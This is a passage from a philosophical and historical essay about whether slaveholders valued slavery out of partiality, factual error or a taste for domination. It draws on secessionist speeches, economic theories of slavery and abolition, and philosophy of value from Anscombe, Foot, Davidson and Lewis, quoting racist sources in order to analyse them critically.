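Judge William Harris spoke for Mississippi to the Georgia legislature on 17 December. In the *Address of William L. Harris*, he complained that promises about fugitive slaves had been broken and that Southerners were shut out of the western territories. He said the North now demanded equality between the races in voting, office, social life and marriage. He concluded that Mississippi would rather see its whole race "immolated in one common funeral pile" than have them live as the equals of Black people. By its race he meant white Mississippians, although the South also had more than four million enslaved people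 by Rhea's count.

If we take Harris literally, partiality cannot explain what he said. The partial master gives extra weight to white people's welfare, but the funeral pile would leave no white people alive. Slavery also could not bring white people wealth or comfort once they were all dead. Harris ranked extinction above equality and gave no further purpose for extinction, unless we count honour.

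Harris preferred death to equality, and the "degradation" he described was equality itself. He did not mention a massacre, though other secessionists did predict horrors. Henry Benning of Georgia told Virginians that abolition would lead to a war in which Black people would exterminate the whites, and he said he would take "pestilence and famine" sooner than see Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, become president. A man who expected such a massacre might have feared for his life and cared little about rank.

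Stephen Hale, Alabama's commissioner to Kentucky, is harder to classify because he used nearly every argument available. In *Stephen F. Hale to Governor Beriah Magoffin*, written ten days after Harris spoke, he valued the South's slaves at four billion dollars, predicted a slave revolt like the one in Haiti, and claimed that slavery benefited both races. Each of these defences depends on factual claims. He then asked what Southern man, whether he owned slaves or not, could bear to see his children live on equal terms with free Black people, and to see fanatics strip the white man of a "title to superiority" that Hale said came from God. Correcting his financial estimate would not have changed his belief in that title, which rested on his theology.

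Hale wanted to keep white people ranked above Black people, and his own letter shows that this was possible without slavery. In the North, he wrote, free Black people remained "a degraded caste" despite every law for their protection. He thought this could not work in the South because too many Black people lived there. Harris similarly saw only two possibilities: a union without slavery, in which white people would have to submit to equality, or slavery without Lincoln's party. Both men valued white people's higher rank and treated slavery as the only reliable means of keeping it.

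The planter John Townsend stated that value most plainly. In October 1860, in *The Doom of Slavery in the Union*, he warned his neighbours on Edisto Island, South Carolina, that abolition would mean "the obliteration of caste" for white men who owned no slaves. He called a white man's colour "a title of nobility" and said the poor white man was prouder of "his privilege of caste" than of anything else. A poor white man could sit on a jury, testify in court, vote, and command in the militia, all of which the law denied to Black people.

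Such pride might depend on a mistake. Equality with someone is degrading only if you think he is beneath you, and Harris called Black people ignorant and incapable of governing themselves. Perhaps equality would have stopped feeling like a disgrace if he had learned that this was false, in which case his judgement was non-basic in Sen's sense. Townsend's version would be hard to correct in this way. He admitted that some free Black men were far richer than the poor white man and owned slaves, but he held that the white man was still their superior in the eye of the law because he was white. Townsend knew that the ranking did not follow achievement, and he presented this as one of its merits.

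There is much less evidence that anyone valued *owning people* for its own sake. Rhea quotes a minister in Richmond who called slavery "the most blessed and beautiful form of social government known", but the minister immediately added that it alone solved the problem of how rich and poor could live together, so he was at least partly praising it as a means. Benjamin Palmer, a Presbyterian minister, said that slavery had shaped Southerners' habits of thought and feeling and that they had a duty from God to preserve it, which expresses attachment to a way of life and a sense of religious duty. Some owners may have loved command for its own sake but avoided saying so in a sermon or a speech to the Senate, in which case public defences would not show it.

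### Were these their real reasons?

People often decide what they want first and find reasons afterwards, and there is good reason to suspect that proslavery writers did this. An introduction to Calhoun's *Slavery as a Positive Good* links the new defence of slavery to the growth of abolitionism, a profitable and expanding economy, and Nat Turner's 1831 slave revolt in Virginia. None of these gave people reason to think that slaves were well off, and the revolt was evidence that they were not.

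Defenders of slavery and serfdom also used the biblical argument when it served their purposes. The Massachusetts senator Charles Sumner, in *The Barbarism of Slavery* (1860), pointed out that Polish nobles had once used the curse on Ham's family to justify holding white serfs. Robert Dabney, a Southern theologian quoted by Rhea, may have believed the biblical argument, but he also recommended it as a tactic because it would force abolitionists to reveal themselves as unbelievers.

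Townsend contradicted himself more plainly. He told his neighbours that their slaves were "as comfortable and free of care as any laborers in the world" and that nobody could persuade them they were miserable. In the same address he warned that Congress might abolish slavery inside the federal forts and dockyards of the South. He feared that any slave who resented a rebuke could then walk twenty minutes to a dockyard, or paddle a canoe to a fort, and be free, and that owners for a hundred miles around would lose control. Since he expected slaves to leave as soon as they could, he did not really believe that they were content, and their comfort was not his reason for owning them.

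If the factual claims were often a pretext, then correcting them would have freed fewer slaves than we might hope, and more owners were favoring their own interests than were mistaken about the facts. But the fear of equality may have been a pretext too. Commissioners needed support for secession from white people, most of whom owned no slaves and would not have gone to war to protect planters' wealth. Townsend seems to have understood this. He told planters that they would lose nine billion dollars in slaves, land and machinery, but he talked to men without slaves about caste. So we could read the whole appeal to race as propaganda that rich men used to protect their property.

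That reading has defenders. In *The Confederacy Was Not a Con Job* (Civil War Memory, 2015), a historian discusses an article by a descendant of Confederate soldiers, who thought that poor whites had risked their lives for other men's riches and got little in return beyond the "shallow satisfaction" of knowing that Black people had even less. The historian grants that observers at the time thought slavery held poor whites back, but warns against applying our own value judgements to them. The warning seems right, because calling the bargain a con assumes that poor whites really wanted money and accepted rank by mistake, and if they wanted rank, they got some of it.

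Propaganda also has to appeal to something its audience cares about. If Harris was insincere, we learn less from his speech about him than about the Georgia legislators, who ordered a thousand copies. Similarly, a speaker who claims that slaves are happy expects some listener to care whether they are, and Calhoun and Hammond were speaking in front of Northern senators. Harris, who was speaking only to Georgians, did not claim that slavery did the enslaved any good. Townsend is an exception, because he made the claim at length to his fellow planters. Perhaps he thought they cared too, or he was reassuring himself.

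Conduct is usually better evidence than speeches. In 1867 Congress put most of the South under military rule and required its states to let Black men vote. Harris resigned as a judge in response and moved to Memphis, Tennessee. His resignation suggests that he did object to equality, and not only to the loss of his property. But Black men could already vote in Tennessee when he moved there, so he evidently did not find equality worse than death.

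## What slavery was kept for, and why it ended

Harris's speech and his move to Memphis support different conclusions, and he was only one man. We can look for the same mismatch on a larger scale by asking where people kept slaves and when they stopped. If masters wanted slaves only for what they produced, people should have kept slaves only where it was profitable and stopped when it no longer was. If some masters wanted mastery for its own sake, we should also find slaves who brought in little or nothing.

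### Where slavery pays

The best-known account of when slavery is profitable is the Nieboer–Domar hypothesis. The Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer tested it at length in 1900, and the economist Evsey Domar revived it in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). Domar began with Russia, where Moscow was fighting long wars and could not pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them land instead. But Russia had plenty of land and few peasants, and the peasants kept leaving for better soil in newly conquered regions. An estate was worth little without peasants, so over about a century the government took away their right to move. By the mid-1600s they were serfs.

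Suppose anyone can have good land for free, and a peasant on his own farm grows 100 bushels a year. A landowner who wants to hire him must pay about 100, or the peasant will farm for himself. Since the hired man also grows about 100, the landowner gains nothing. If the law ties the peasant to the estate and he can survive on 40, the landowner keeps 60. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, although any two can.

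Now suppose the population grows until one more worker adds only 45 bushels. The landowner can hire a free man for about 45, which is little more than the cost of feeding a slave, and does not have to stop him from running away. On this hypothesis, slavery ends when free labourers are so poor that landowners gain nothing by owning them.

Russia and the American South fit the hypothesis well. In the South, settlers had taken vast amounts of fertile land and had too few people to work it. But the North had free land too, and Domar could not fully explain why it used so few slaves. England is also hard to explain, because the Black Death made labour scarce there after 1348 and yet serfdom did not come back. Domar's answer was that landowners also need a government willing and able to hold workers down, but his model does not predict when they will have one. He accepted that free land is neither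 necessary nor sufficient for slavery.

Later tests partly support the hypothesis. In *Does land abundance explain African institutions?*, Fenske (2012) studied 1,205 pre-industrial societies and found that slavery was most common at middling population densities. This is roughly what we should expect, since a very small population cannot spare people to guard slaves and a very large one has cheap labour. But heat, malaria and rugged terrain also predicted slavery, and he did not think the results fully supported any one theory. In an earlier version of the paper, Fenske reported that land and population explained differences between regions of the world but not differences within them. Klein and Ogilvie found that economic fundamentals helped shape serfdom in Bohemia, though politics mattered too.

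So the payoff explains a good deal about where slavery existed. It is weaker evidence of what masters wanted, because a dominating master also likes profit and can most easily afford to own people where they pay for themselves. The mistaken, partial and dominating masters would all own slaves in Mississippi. To tell them apart, we need to look at places where slaves were a poor investment.

### Slaves kept for honour

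Orlando Patterson studied many such places in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982). His sixty-six societies came from the anthropologist George Murdock's list of 186 world cultures. According to The New York Review of Books, he chose the slaveholding ones with enough evidence to study. He included societies whose economies hardly depended on slaves because he thought they were more typical than Rome or Virginia.

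Patterson found no economic motive for slavery among the Tupinamba of South America. A warrior kept a captive to display his own courage, and the community eventually killed and ate the captive, sometimes as long as fifteen years later. One captive told a missionary that he did not much mind being eaten, but was upset that he could not take revenge first and that he, the son of an important man, had no paint or feathers.

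On the northwest coast of North America, the fishing was so good that masters and slaves consumed much the same things. Owners killed slaves at funerals and buried them under the posts of new houses. At potlatches, rival leaders gave away or destroyed property and competed to kill the most slaves. An Aleut whose son or nephew had died in an accident might throw slaves off a cliff in front of their parents, hoping the parents' grief would console him.

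In many African societies a man's prestige depended on how many dependants he had, and buying slaves was one way to get more. These slaves often lived at the same economic level as their masters. Patterson concluded that the "real sweetness of mastery" lay in knowing that another human being lived only for you, rather than directly in profit.

If he is right, dominating masters have been common. But wanting slaves for honour is not quite the same as wanting them for their own sake. A leader at a potlatch killed slaves and destroyed other valuable property. If he could have won the same standing by destroying more of the other property, slaves were just one means of showing off. The Tupinamba are a harder case, because a warrior could not get the honour of holding an enemy captive in any other way. Domination seems to have been part of what he valued, so a machine that did all the captive's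 work could not have replaced the captive.

We should be careful with this evidence because much of it comes from missionaries, traders and other outsiders. Patterson warns that accounts of Aztec and Dahomean sacrifices may be exaggerated. In *Aboriginal Slavery on the Northwest Coast of North America* (1997), the anthropologist Leland Donald argued that slaves there did more valuable work than earlier scholars had thought. If so, that would weaken the claim that owners kept slaves only for show, but it would make the killings stronger evidence that owners cared about more than the work, since they were killing useful workers.

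Patterson also claims to know what every master felt "in his heart of hearts", but his statistics describe laws and customs, so they cannot show that. In twenty-eight of the forty-five societies for which he had data, a master could kill his slave with impunity. Yet he rated the general treatment of slaves as mild in nearly 80 percent of fifty-eight societies. Perhaps masters enjoyed having a power they seldom used, or perhaps most of them did not care much about it.

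Slaves who made no profit could also be useful. Sharman and Zarakol, in *Global Slavery in the Making of States and International Orders*, describe rulers who used slaves as soldiers and administrators to centralise power. These rulers wanted reliable servants, and might have been equally satisfied with a loyal civil service.

Sometimes a means seems to have become an end. Domar noticed that Russian novels of the early nineteenth century rank a landowner by how many "souls" he owns and seldom mention how much land he has. Counting souls made economic sense when peasants were scarce, and people apparently kept doing it after the scarcity ended. Domar thought that owners might likewise keep slaves for prestige after slavery stopped being profitable. Armstrong suggested the same kind of change when he said that owners might come to value racism for itself.

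### Attitudes that outlived slavery

One place to look for this change is the South, because attitudes can outlast the institution. *The Political Legacy of American Slavery* (2016), by Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, compares white Southerners' views today with the share of their county's population that was enslaved in 1860. An earlier draft used polls of more than 39,000 Southern whites, according to Facing South's *How slavery continues to shape Southern politics* (2013). Whites in counties that once had many slaves were more likely to be Republicans and to oppose affirmative action. They also expressed more racial resentment and colder feelings towards Black people.

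Acharya and colleagues tested whether white residents were reacting to the large Black populations that these counties often still have, and found that this did not account for the pattern. They think that after emancipation, white Southerners had economic and political reasons to keep Black workers under control, so they reinforced racist norms, which parents then passed on to their children. The link with slavery was weaker in counties that adopted tractors early and so needed less Black labour, which supports this explanation.

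The evidence from tractors suggests that people cultivated these attitudes partly because they were profitable. But many families kept them long after machines had taken over the cotton harvest, which is some evidence that people had come to hold them for their own sake. That evidence is limited, because people can vote Republican or oppose affirmative action for reasons unrelated to race, and we can infer little about any particular resident from county averages. The attitudes are also about racial rank, as Townsend's and Hale's were, rather than about owning people.

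### Did Britain abolish slavery because it had stopped paying?

The historian Eric Williams wrote in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that economic change was the main cause of abolition. He argued that profits from slaves and sugar had helped to finance British industry, but that the British Caribbean declined after the United States became independent, and manufacturers no longer wanted to protect its expensive sugar from competition. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of its empire in 1833. Williams accepted that some abolitionists were sincere, but he thought they succeeded because powerful economic interests had turned against the planters.

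The historian Seymour Drescher disputed the timing of this story in *Econocide* (1977). He used trade figures to show that the British Caribbean was about as important to British trade in the years around 1807 as it had ever been. Britain had also recently captured fertile land in Trinidad and Guiana, where planters could have used many more slaves. The serious decline came after Britain banned the slave trade, and largely because of the ban. Drescher's title is his word for this economic suicide.

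Britain then spent decades trying to stop other countries from trading in slaves. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), by the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, estimates that this campaign cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. Much of the cost was lost business and more expensive sugar, so the total depends on guesses about how trade would have gone without the campaign. But the estimate would have to be very wrong for the campaign to look profitable. In the 1830s Parliament also agreed to compensate slave owners, though not the people they had enslaved. The £20 million payment was about 40 percent of the government's annual spending.

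I think Drescher's evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that Britain gave up slavery because it had become worthless. But the British had not necessarily become impartial. Kaufmann and Pape argue that many campaigners were religious people who wanted to cleanse their own country of sin and felt no great kinship with Africans. Most voters also had little to lose. In the earlier example, masters gained 10 from slavery and the enslaved lost 30, so a master would give it up only if he weighted the welfare of the enslaved at more than one third of his own. A man in Manchester who received just 1 of that 10, and cared nothing for the planters, would give it up at any weight above one thirtieth. This may be why the movement that ended slavery in Jamaica had so much support in England and so little among Jamaica's planters. In Nussbaum and Sen's terms, the planters mostly suffered object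 failure, and we have no reason to think that many of them rejected the value.

Williams's account implies that slavery could last as long as it profited the people with the power to keep it, which could have been a long time. Domar explains why economic progress need not end it. An owner compares the extra output he would get from a free worker with the extra cost of employing him. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and costs 70, while a slave produces 80 and costs 30. The country would produce more with free labour, but the owner makes 50 from the slave and only 30 from the free worker. If new machinery raises the free worker's output to 150, it may also raise his wage to 110. The owner would then make 40 from him and would still prefer the slave.

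*Value evolution*, an essay on an online forum, claims that farm machinery would have ended slavery in the South within about fifteen years if there had been no Civil War. A reader replied that machines did not take over cotton picking until the mid-twentieth century. Domar found no good evidence that American slavery was dying out before the war. An economic account of slavery's end therefore has to allow that, without the war, it might have survived for several more generations.

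### Did its injustice help to end it?

The people with the strongest reason to end slavery were the enslaved, and accounts that look only at planters and Parliament leave them out. The philosopher Joshua Cohen gave them a central place in *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997). His argument has four steps:

1. Slavery conflicts sharply with the slaves' basic interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity.
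2. Slavery is unjust because, given this conflict, nobody could expect slaves to accept it in a free, reasonable and informed agreement.
3. The same conflict makes slavery less viable, since slaves resist it and owners have to spend effort on controlling them.
4. When we say that slavery ended partly because it was unjust, we explain something that we would miss if we said only that it conflicted with the slaves' interests.

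Patterson's data support the third step. In about 70 percent of the societies he could classify, masters recognised and encouraged the *peculium*, property that a slave could use but the master legally owned. Patterson thinks they did so because slaves do not work willingly, and a little property and the hope of buying their freedom gave them a reason to work. Even masters with almost unlimited power had to give slaves some of what they wanted. Sometimes concessions failed, as in 1791, when the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began a revolt that destroyed the richest slave colony in the Caribbean.

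But slaves have resisted for nearly as long as slavery has existed, and slavery lasted for thousands of years. Patterson notes that it flourished on a large scale in Korea for more than a thousand years. Cohen can reply that resistance makes slavery weaker than its alternatives, and that this matters most when slave societies compete with free societies to which slaves can escape. That is plausible, though it means injustice can take a very long time to end an institution.

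Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, objects to the fourth step. In *Moral Facts and Best Explanations* (2001) he argues that we do not need moral facts to explain events such as the end of slavery. Slaves ran away and rebelled because they were hungry, beaten and humiliated, and Leiter thinks that saying their treatment was also unjust adds nothing to this explanation.

Cohen's best answer appeals to the slaves' allies. Prisons also conflict with the interests of the people inside them, yet prisons persist. One difference is that few outsiders think a burglar is entitled to go free, while a great many came to think that slaves were. So the conflict of interests alone doesn't explain why slavery ended. Leiter can reply that the missing factor is the outsiders' *belief* that slavery was unjust, which they could act on whether or not it was true. Cohen thinks they believed it partly because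 it was true. But a person who was moved by a description of a slave ship was moved by the chains and the dead bodies, which Leiter can cite without mentioning injustice.

I think Leiter has the better argument if injustice is a further fact on top of how slaves were treated. But if being unjust consists in treating people in ways they could not reasonably accept, the two explanations describe the same thing, so they don't compete. Realists and anti-realists can both accept this.

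Cohen's argument matters for our question even without its fourth step. It suggests that slavery is hard to maintain because of what slaves are like, whatever their masters value. Even if a master loves domination for its own sake and nothing in his own mind ever stops him, he still has to get another person to go along with it.

### Truth, wealth or luck

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer points out that over the last few centuries many societies have turned against slavery, torture, conquest and the subjection of women. These changes all go in roughly the same direction, and Huemer thinks the best explanation is that some people came to see moral truths and gradually persuaded others. If he is right, slavery was always likely to end eventually, provided people remained free to think and argue.

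The economist Robin Hanson offers a different explanation, which Scott Alexander quotes and defends in *Contra Huemer On Morals*. Surveys show that richer countries tend to have more liberal values, and that countries become more liberal as they grow richer. Hanson thinks wealth mostly causes these values. Huemer replied that it is unclear why evolution would have given us a gene that makes us liberal only in rich societies, since almost all our ancestors were poor. But people can respond to their circumstances without a separate gene for each response, as they do in Alexander's example of taking the bus to save money.

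Wealth does not explain abolition itself very well. Patterson observes that slavery often grew as civilisations flourished, as it did in Greece and Rome. Chile was poor when it declared in 1811 that no more children would be born slaves, and so was Mexico when it abolished slavery in 1829. The Netherlands, one of the richest countries in the world, kept slavery in its colonies until 1863. Hanson's theory may do better at explaining why hardly anyone in a rich country now wants slavery back.

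On slavery specifically, Alexander suggests that people find it easy to have principles when nothing tempts them to break them. Compassion and hostility to outsiders are both natural to us, and we cultivate whichever suits our situation. The South developed an elaborate racism to go with growing cotton, while the North, where cotton would not grow, came to believe that slavery was wrong. This fits both the planters and what Domar says about payoffs. It also implies that slavery could return if it became tempting enough. It explains the British less well, since they gave up a good deal of money, although most of them had never received much of that money.

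The answer Huemer's method gives depends on when someone applies it. Alexander asks what someone would have concluded in 1750, when Europeans had been conquering colonies for about three hundred years. By Huemer's method, they might have decided that colonialism was the moral truth. They could have said the same about Atlantic slavery, which had been growing for nearly as long. The societies that later abolished slavery also did not decide independently. Britain pressed other countries to sign treaties against the slave trade and sent its navy to enforce them. Agreement reached under that kind of pressure is not much evidence that abolition was right.

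The philosopher Hanno Sauer believes in moral progress but thinks it does not require moral facts. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), he argues that realists have no convergence to explain, because people in all cultures have agreed on basic values from the start. The Greek case partly supports him, since the Greeks knew that enslavement was a disaster for the person enslaved. But Harris and his audience in Georgia did not obviously share basic values with the people they enslaved, unless we define those values very vaguely.

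Other writers think abolition depended heavily on luck. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argued in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many people in Britain disliked slavery long before anyone organised against it, so their dislike alone cannot explain the movement. He gives much of the credit to the American Revolution. Britons and Americans accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after losing the war, the British had reason to prove their virtue, which they could do by opposing the slave trade. The war also split the empire's slaveholders between two countries. If the colonies had stayed, planters from Virginia and South Carolina could have joined those from Jamaica to defend slavery in London.

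Drawing on Brown's work, the philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that we should take seriously the possibility of slavery still being legal and widespread today. A small number of Quakers did a great deal to start the campaign against slavery, and it is easy to imagine them failing. Gregory of Nyssa had condemned slavery about fourteen hundred years earlier, and no movement followed.

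The best evidence against this view is that abolition began in several places. Vermont banned adult slavery in its constitution of 1777, Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780, and the rebels of Saint-Domingue freed themselves without waiting for British abolitionists. If the British campaign had failed, another might have succeeded. But these events all happened within a few decades, in countries that fought each other and whose people read each other's pamphlets, so they may share a cause that might never have arisen. Abolition could also be reversed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802.

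Even if abolition depended on luck, the abolitionists' values were not necessarily arbitrary. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because mould happened to grow on one of his dishes, but penicillin would have killed bacteria even if he had not noticed. A realist can likewise say that humanity was lucky to learn that slavery is wrong, though if Brown and MacAskill are right, the realist cannot easily claim that humanity was bound to learn it.

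A modern economy does not reliably prevent slavery. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were both industrial states, yet Germany forced millions of foreigners to work in its factories and on its farms, and the Soviet Union ran a vast system of labour camps. Germany's forced labour ended because the country lost the Second World War, and until then its rulers had shown no sign of giving it up.

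## Whether just anything can be valued for its own sake

Hume's remark about the scratched finger assumes that a person could prefer anything at all. Several philosophers deny this, arguing that to value something, a person must see something in it that other people could understand as worth wanting. This *intelligibility requirement* is a weak limit, because an intelligible value may still be foolish, cruel or inconsistent with everything else its holder believes. If slavery failed even this test, we could conclude that nobody had ever valued it for its own sake, whatever they said.

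### Mud, clasped hands, radios and pins

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed an experiment for anyone who thinks that people can want anything. You tell someone, "I want a saucer of mud." They will probably ask what for, and you reply that you don't want it for anything, you just want it. If they take you seriously, they will try to find out what you see in the mud. Perhaps it is a symbol of something, or you enjoy the feel of it, or you want something to call your own. Any of these answers would explain the desire. But if you reject them all and insist that you just want mud, Anscombe thinks you are talking nonsense.

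Anscombe agrees with Hume that asking why someone wants something ends somewhere, but she thinks it ends when we learn what is good or bad about the thing. In Hume's example, a man exercises to stay healthy, and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. He has explained what is bad about sickness, whereas someone who wants a saucer of mud and says only "I just want it" hasn't explained what is good about the mud.

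In *On Desiring the Desirable*, Bond (1981) identifies two conditions in Anscombe's account of wanting. A person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and that good "must really be one of the many forms of good". He can still be wrong about whether the object has it. A collector may wrongly think a painting is beautiful, but we understand why he wants it because beauty is a real form of good.

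Philippa Foot, a colleague of Anscombe's at Oxford, applied a similar idea to moral judgement in *Moral Beliefs* (1959). She was arguing against philosophers who thought the facts never limit what a person can call good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* gives her example of someone who is proud of laying one hand over the other three times in an hour. This makes no sense without some special background, such as a stroke that has made the movement difficult. A person can be proud only of what he takes to be an achievement or advantage, so "even feelings are logically vulnerable to facts". Foot then imagined a man who thinks it his duty to clasp his hands three times an hour and praises others for doing it. However warmly he speaks, we cannot take him to be judging that hand-clasping is good until we know what he thinks the point of it is.

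Foot's stroke patient also shows that the requirement excludes little. We can invent a background for almost any act. A religious ceremony, for example, would make hand-clasping understandable. But we cannot understand someone's valuing hand-clasping when no such background exists.

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He does not want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn used this case against the view that a desire is just a disposition to bring something about, and that having one gives a person a reason to act. In the example he has such a disposition, but he could not see how it made turning on the radios sensible.

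In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss suppose that the radio man's behavior depends on his beliefs, so it is more than a twitch. He goes into a room if he thinks there are radios inside, but stays out if he thinks someone has wired them to explosives. Yet when he asks himself why he turns radios on, he can find nothing good about doing it. Smithies and Weiss argue that we have a reason to do something, in the sense of what is rational given our information, only if it would be rational to believe on reflection that we have one. They conclude that the radio man has no reason to turn on radios, and therefore no desire to, even though someone who recorded only his choices would say he had a strong preference for it.

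Their explanation is that he never feels attracted to turning radios on. So if he began to feel attracted to it, he would have some reason to do it, even though a playing radio would be no more use to him than before. On this account, the limit is on how a person wants something, and there is hardly any restriction on what he can want. Anscombe would still ask what he found attractive about turning radios on.

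The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin imagined a man who pushes pins into people because he likes pushing pins into resilient surfaces. He bears the people no grudge and takes no pleasure in their pain, and a tennis ball would suit him just as well. Berlin thought we would wonder whether this man was sane, rather than regard him as someone with an unusual moral code. He believed that people pursue many ultimate ends, which often conflict and cannot be ranked on a common scale. But he thought these ends were "not infinitely many: they must be within the human horizon", a passage that Gushee quotes in *A First Encounter with Isaiah Berlin*.

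The pin man differs from the man who wants mud because we can see what he enjoys, just as we can see why many people like popping bubble wrap. But we cannot understand how he can hear someone scream and find no reason to use a tennis ball instead. So Berlin's example suggests a stronger requirement than Anscombe's, that to be intelligible a person must also respond to certain things, such as other people's pain.

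### Why interpreters need limits

If we can't understand how someone could value a thing for its own sake, that might tell us only about ourselves. The way we find out what anyone wants gives us one reason to think it tells us more.

Suppose a woman walks to a well every morning and drinks. The obvious explanation is that she is thirsty and believes the well contains water. But her behaviour also fits with her wanting to die and believing the water is poisoned. If she is still alive a year later, we can add that she thinks the poison takes fifty years to work. As long as we can give her any beliefs and desires we like, nothing she does can show which explanation is right.

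Donald Davidson argued that interpreters escape this problem only by assuming that other people are mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. He called this the *principle of charity*. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he imagines that a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "handsome yawl". The two boats differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. If your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently from you, since otherwise he has made a strange mistake about a mast in plain sight. In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson applied the principle to values as well, writing that we try to find a person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". He thought that if we failed badly enough at this, we would no longer have grounds for saying that the person had any beliefs or desires.

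David Lewis stated the rules more exactly in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Under one of Lewis's principles, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. That principle alone would not help with the woman at the well, since someone who wanted to die would have good reason to drink what she thought was poison. Lewis therefore added his own principle of charity, under which we should give Karl the beliefs and desires that it would make sense for someone living his life to acquire. If Karl's experience was misleading, we should expect him to have made mistakes.

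Lewis later gave an example of the kind of desire that charity rules out. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he says we should take a man to have a basic desire for long life, rather than a desire for long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. If the man was born on a Tuesday, both desires lead him to do the same things. We can tell which one he has only by presuming something about what people are likely to want.

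These arguments show that we could not interpret someone if we allowed that he might value just anything. But they do not show that any particular value is impossible. A man who eats when he is hungry, loves his children and laughs at jokes might also clasp his hands three times an hour for no reason he can give. We could still interpret him, because the rest of his life makes sense. The principle of charity rules out only a mind made up entirely of such values, and it does so only if a person's desires are whatever desires the best interpretation would attribute to him. Davidson and Lewis both accepted something like this assumption. A critic can reply that some creature might have desires we could never identify.

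Charity can also mislead us about slaveholders. If we try to interpret Judge Harris as loving what we consider good, we will be tempted to decide that he was a mistaken master who would have agreed with us if he had known more biology. Under Lewis's less comforting version of charity, we ask what a person might come to want after living as Harris did, in a society that gave him authority and respect and reserved both for white men. Someone with that life could easily come to love rank for its own sake.

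### Wanting what one sees no good in

Anscombe's claim about wanting belongs to an old tradition. In *Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum (2013) says the thesis of that name is usually understood as the view that people think everything they desire or pursue is in some way good. He mentions an even more radical version, which adds that people desire whatever they think good.

Michael Stocker rejected both claims in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). He described a politician who used to work hard to relieve suffering but, after years of disappointment, no longer cares, even though he still sees how much good he could do. The politician is a counterexample only to the converse claim. Stocker also argued that harm can attract people directly, as when someone wants to hurt an enemy because it will be bad for the enemy. That is a problem for the thesis itself, although its defenders can reply that the avenger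 sees some good in getting even.

J. David Velleman thought such replies make wicked people sound too nice. Anscombe had suggested that Satan, who says "Evil be thou my good" in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, might see something good in refusing to submit to anyone. In *The Guise of the Good* (1992), Velleman objects that this is a rather sappy Satan, who still needs something good to aim at, and that a more convincing devil would want evil because it was evil. On Velleman's view, to desire something is to regard it as something to bring about, which doesn't require approving of it. People in despair or in a rage may want to do something precisely because it is destructive.

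Defenders of the thesis could save it by calling anything that attracts a person "good" in his eyes, but then it would exclude nothing. Yao (2019) argues in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable* that the thesis has to restrict what people can see in the objects of their desires. This restriction makes the thesis more interesting and easier to refute, since one person who wants something outside the permitted range would be enough.

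Stocker and Velleman seem right about wanting, but valuing is different. Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. He sees nothing worthwhile in doing so and would be glad to lose the urge. A master who hits a slave in a temper and is ashamed afterwards may be like the squash player. But a master who arranges his life around command, and teaches his sons to do the same, *values* command. It would be very strange if he could not say anything he liked about it. The intelligibility requirement is therefore more plausible as a limit on fundamental values than as a limit on everything people want.

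### Putting the question to a master

The dominating master, who keeps his slaves even though machines would serve him equally well, can explain what he sees in owning people. He may like knowing that another human being lives only for him, which Patterson called the sweetness of mastery. He may enjoy being looked up to, or never having to take orders. Townsend's poor white men were proud of their caste, and a Tupinamba warrior was proud of his captive. Most people want to be important to somebody and to have their neighbours' respect, so we can understand what these men wanted. Former slaves could see the attraction too. Roman freedmen often bought slaves, though many presumably just wanted the work done.

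Harris's preference comes closest to an unintelligible desire, like wanting a saucer of mud for no reason. If he had said only that he would rather see white people extinct than equal to Black people, and had refused to explain, we might not have understood him. But he called equality a degradation, and we can understand people who prefer death to disgrace. Readers likewise understand Milton's Satan, who would rather reign in hell than serve in heaven.

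Anscombe knew that her requirement would not exclude cruelty. To show how "what for?" questions come to an end, she chose an example no reader would approve of. Some Nazis are trapped and certain to be killed, and one of them sets up a mortar near a compound full of Jewish children. Asked why, he says it is the best way to kill the children. Asked why he wants to kill them, he says it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. The answer is monstrous, but it makes clear what he finds desirable about the killing, so for Anscombe the questions can stop there.

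Someone might object that her account also requires the good a person has in mind to be a real form of good, and that neither mastery nor what befits a Nazi is a real good. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Practice of Value* (2001) that we understand concepts of false values partly through the real values to which they aspire. On this view, a planter's honour may be a sham, but we can understand it because we know what it is to deserve respect. Raz adds that the practices which create friendship also create forms of betrayal and exploitation. Similarly, where people admire courage, a man can seek admiration by humiliating a captive. This doesn't make the captor's honour worth having, and Raz denies that a practice is good just because the people who engage in it think so.

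The dominating master is also quite unlike Berlin's pin man, who does not care whether he has a person or a tennis ball in front of him. The master cares a great deal, because a tennis ball has no will for him to overrule. Even owners who spoke of slaves as tools treated them as having wills, since they threatened them and offered them rewards.

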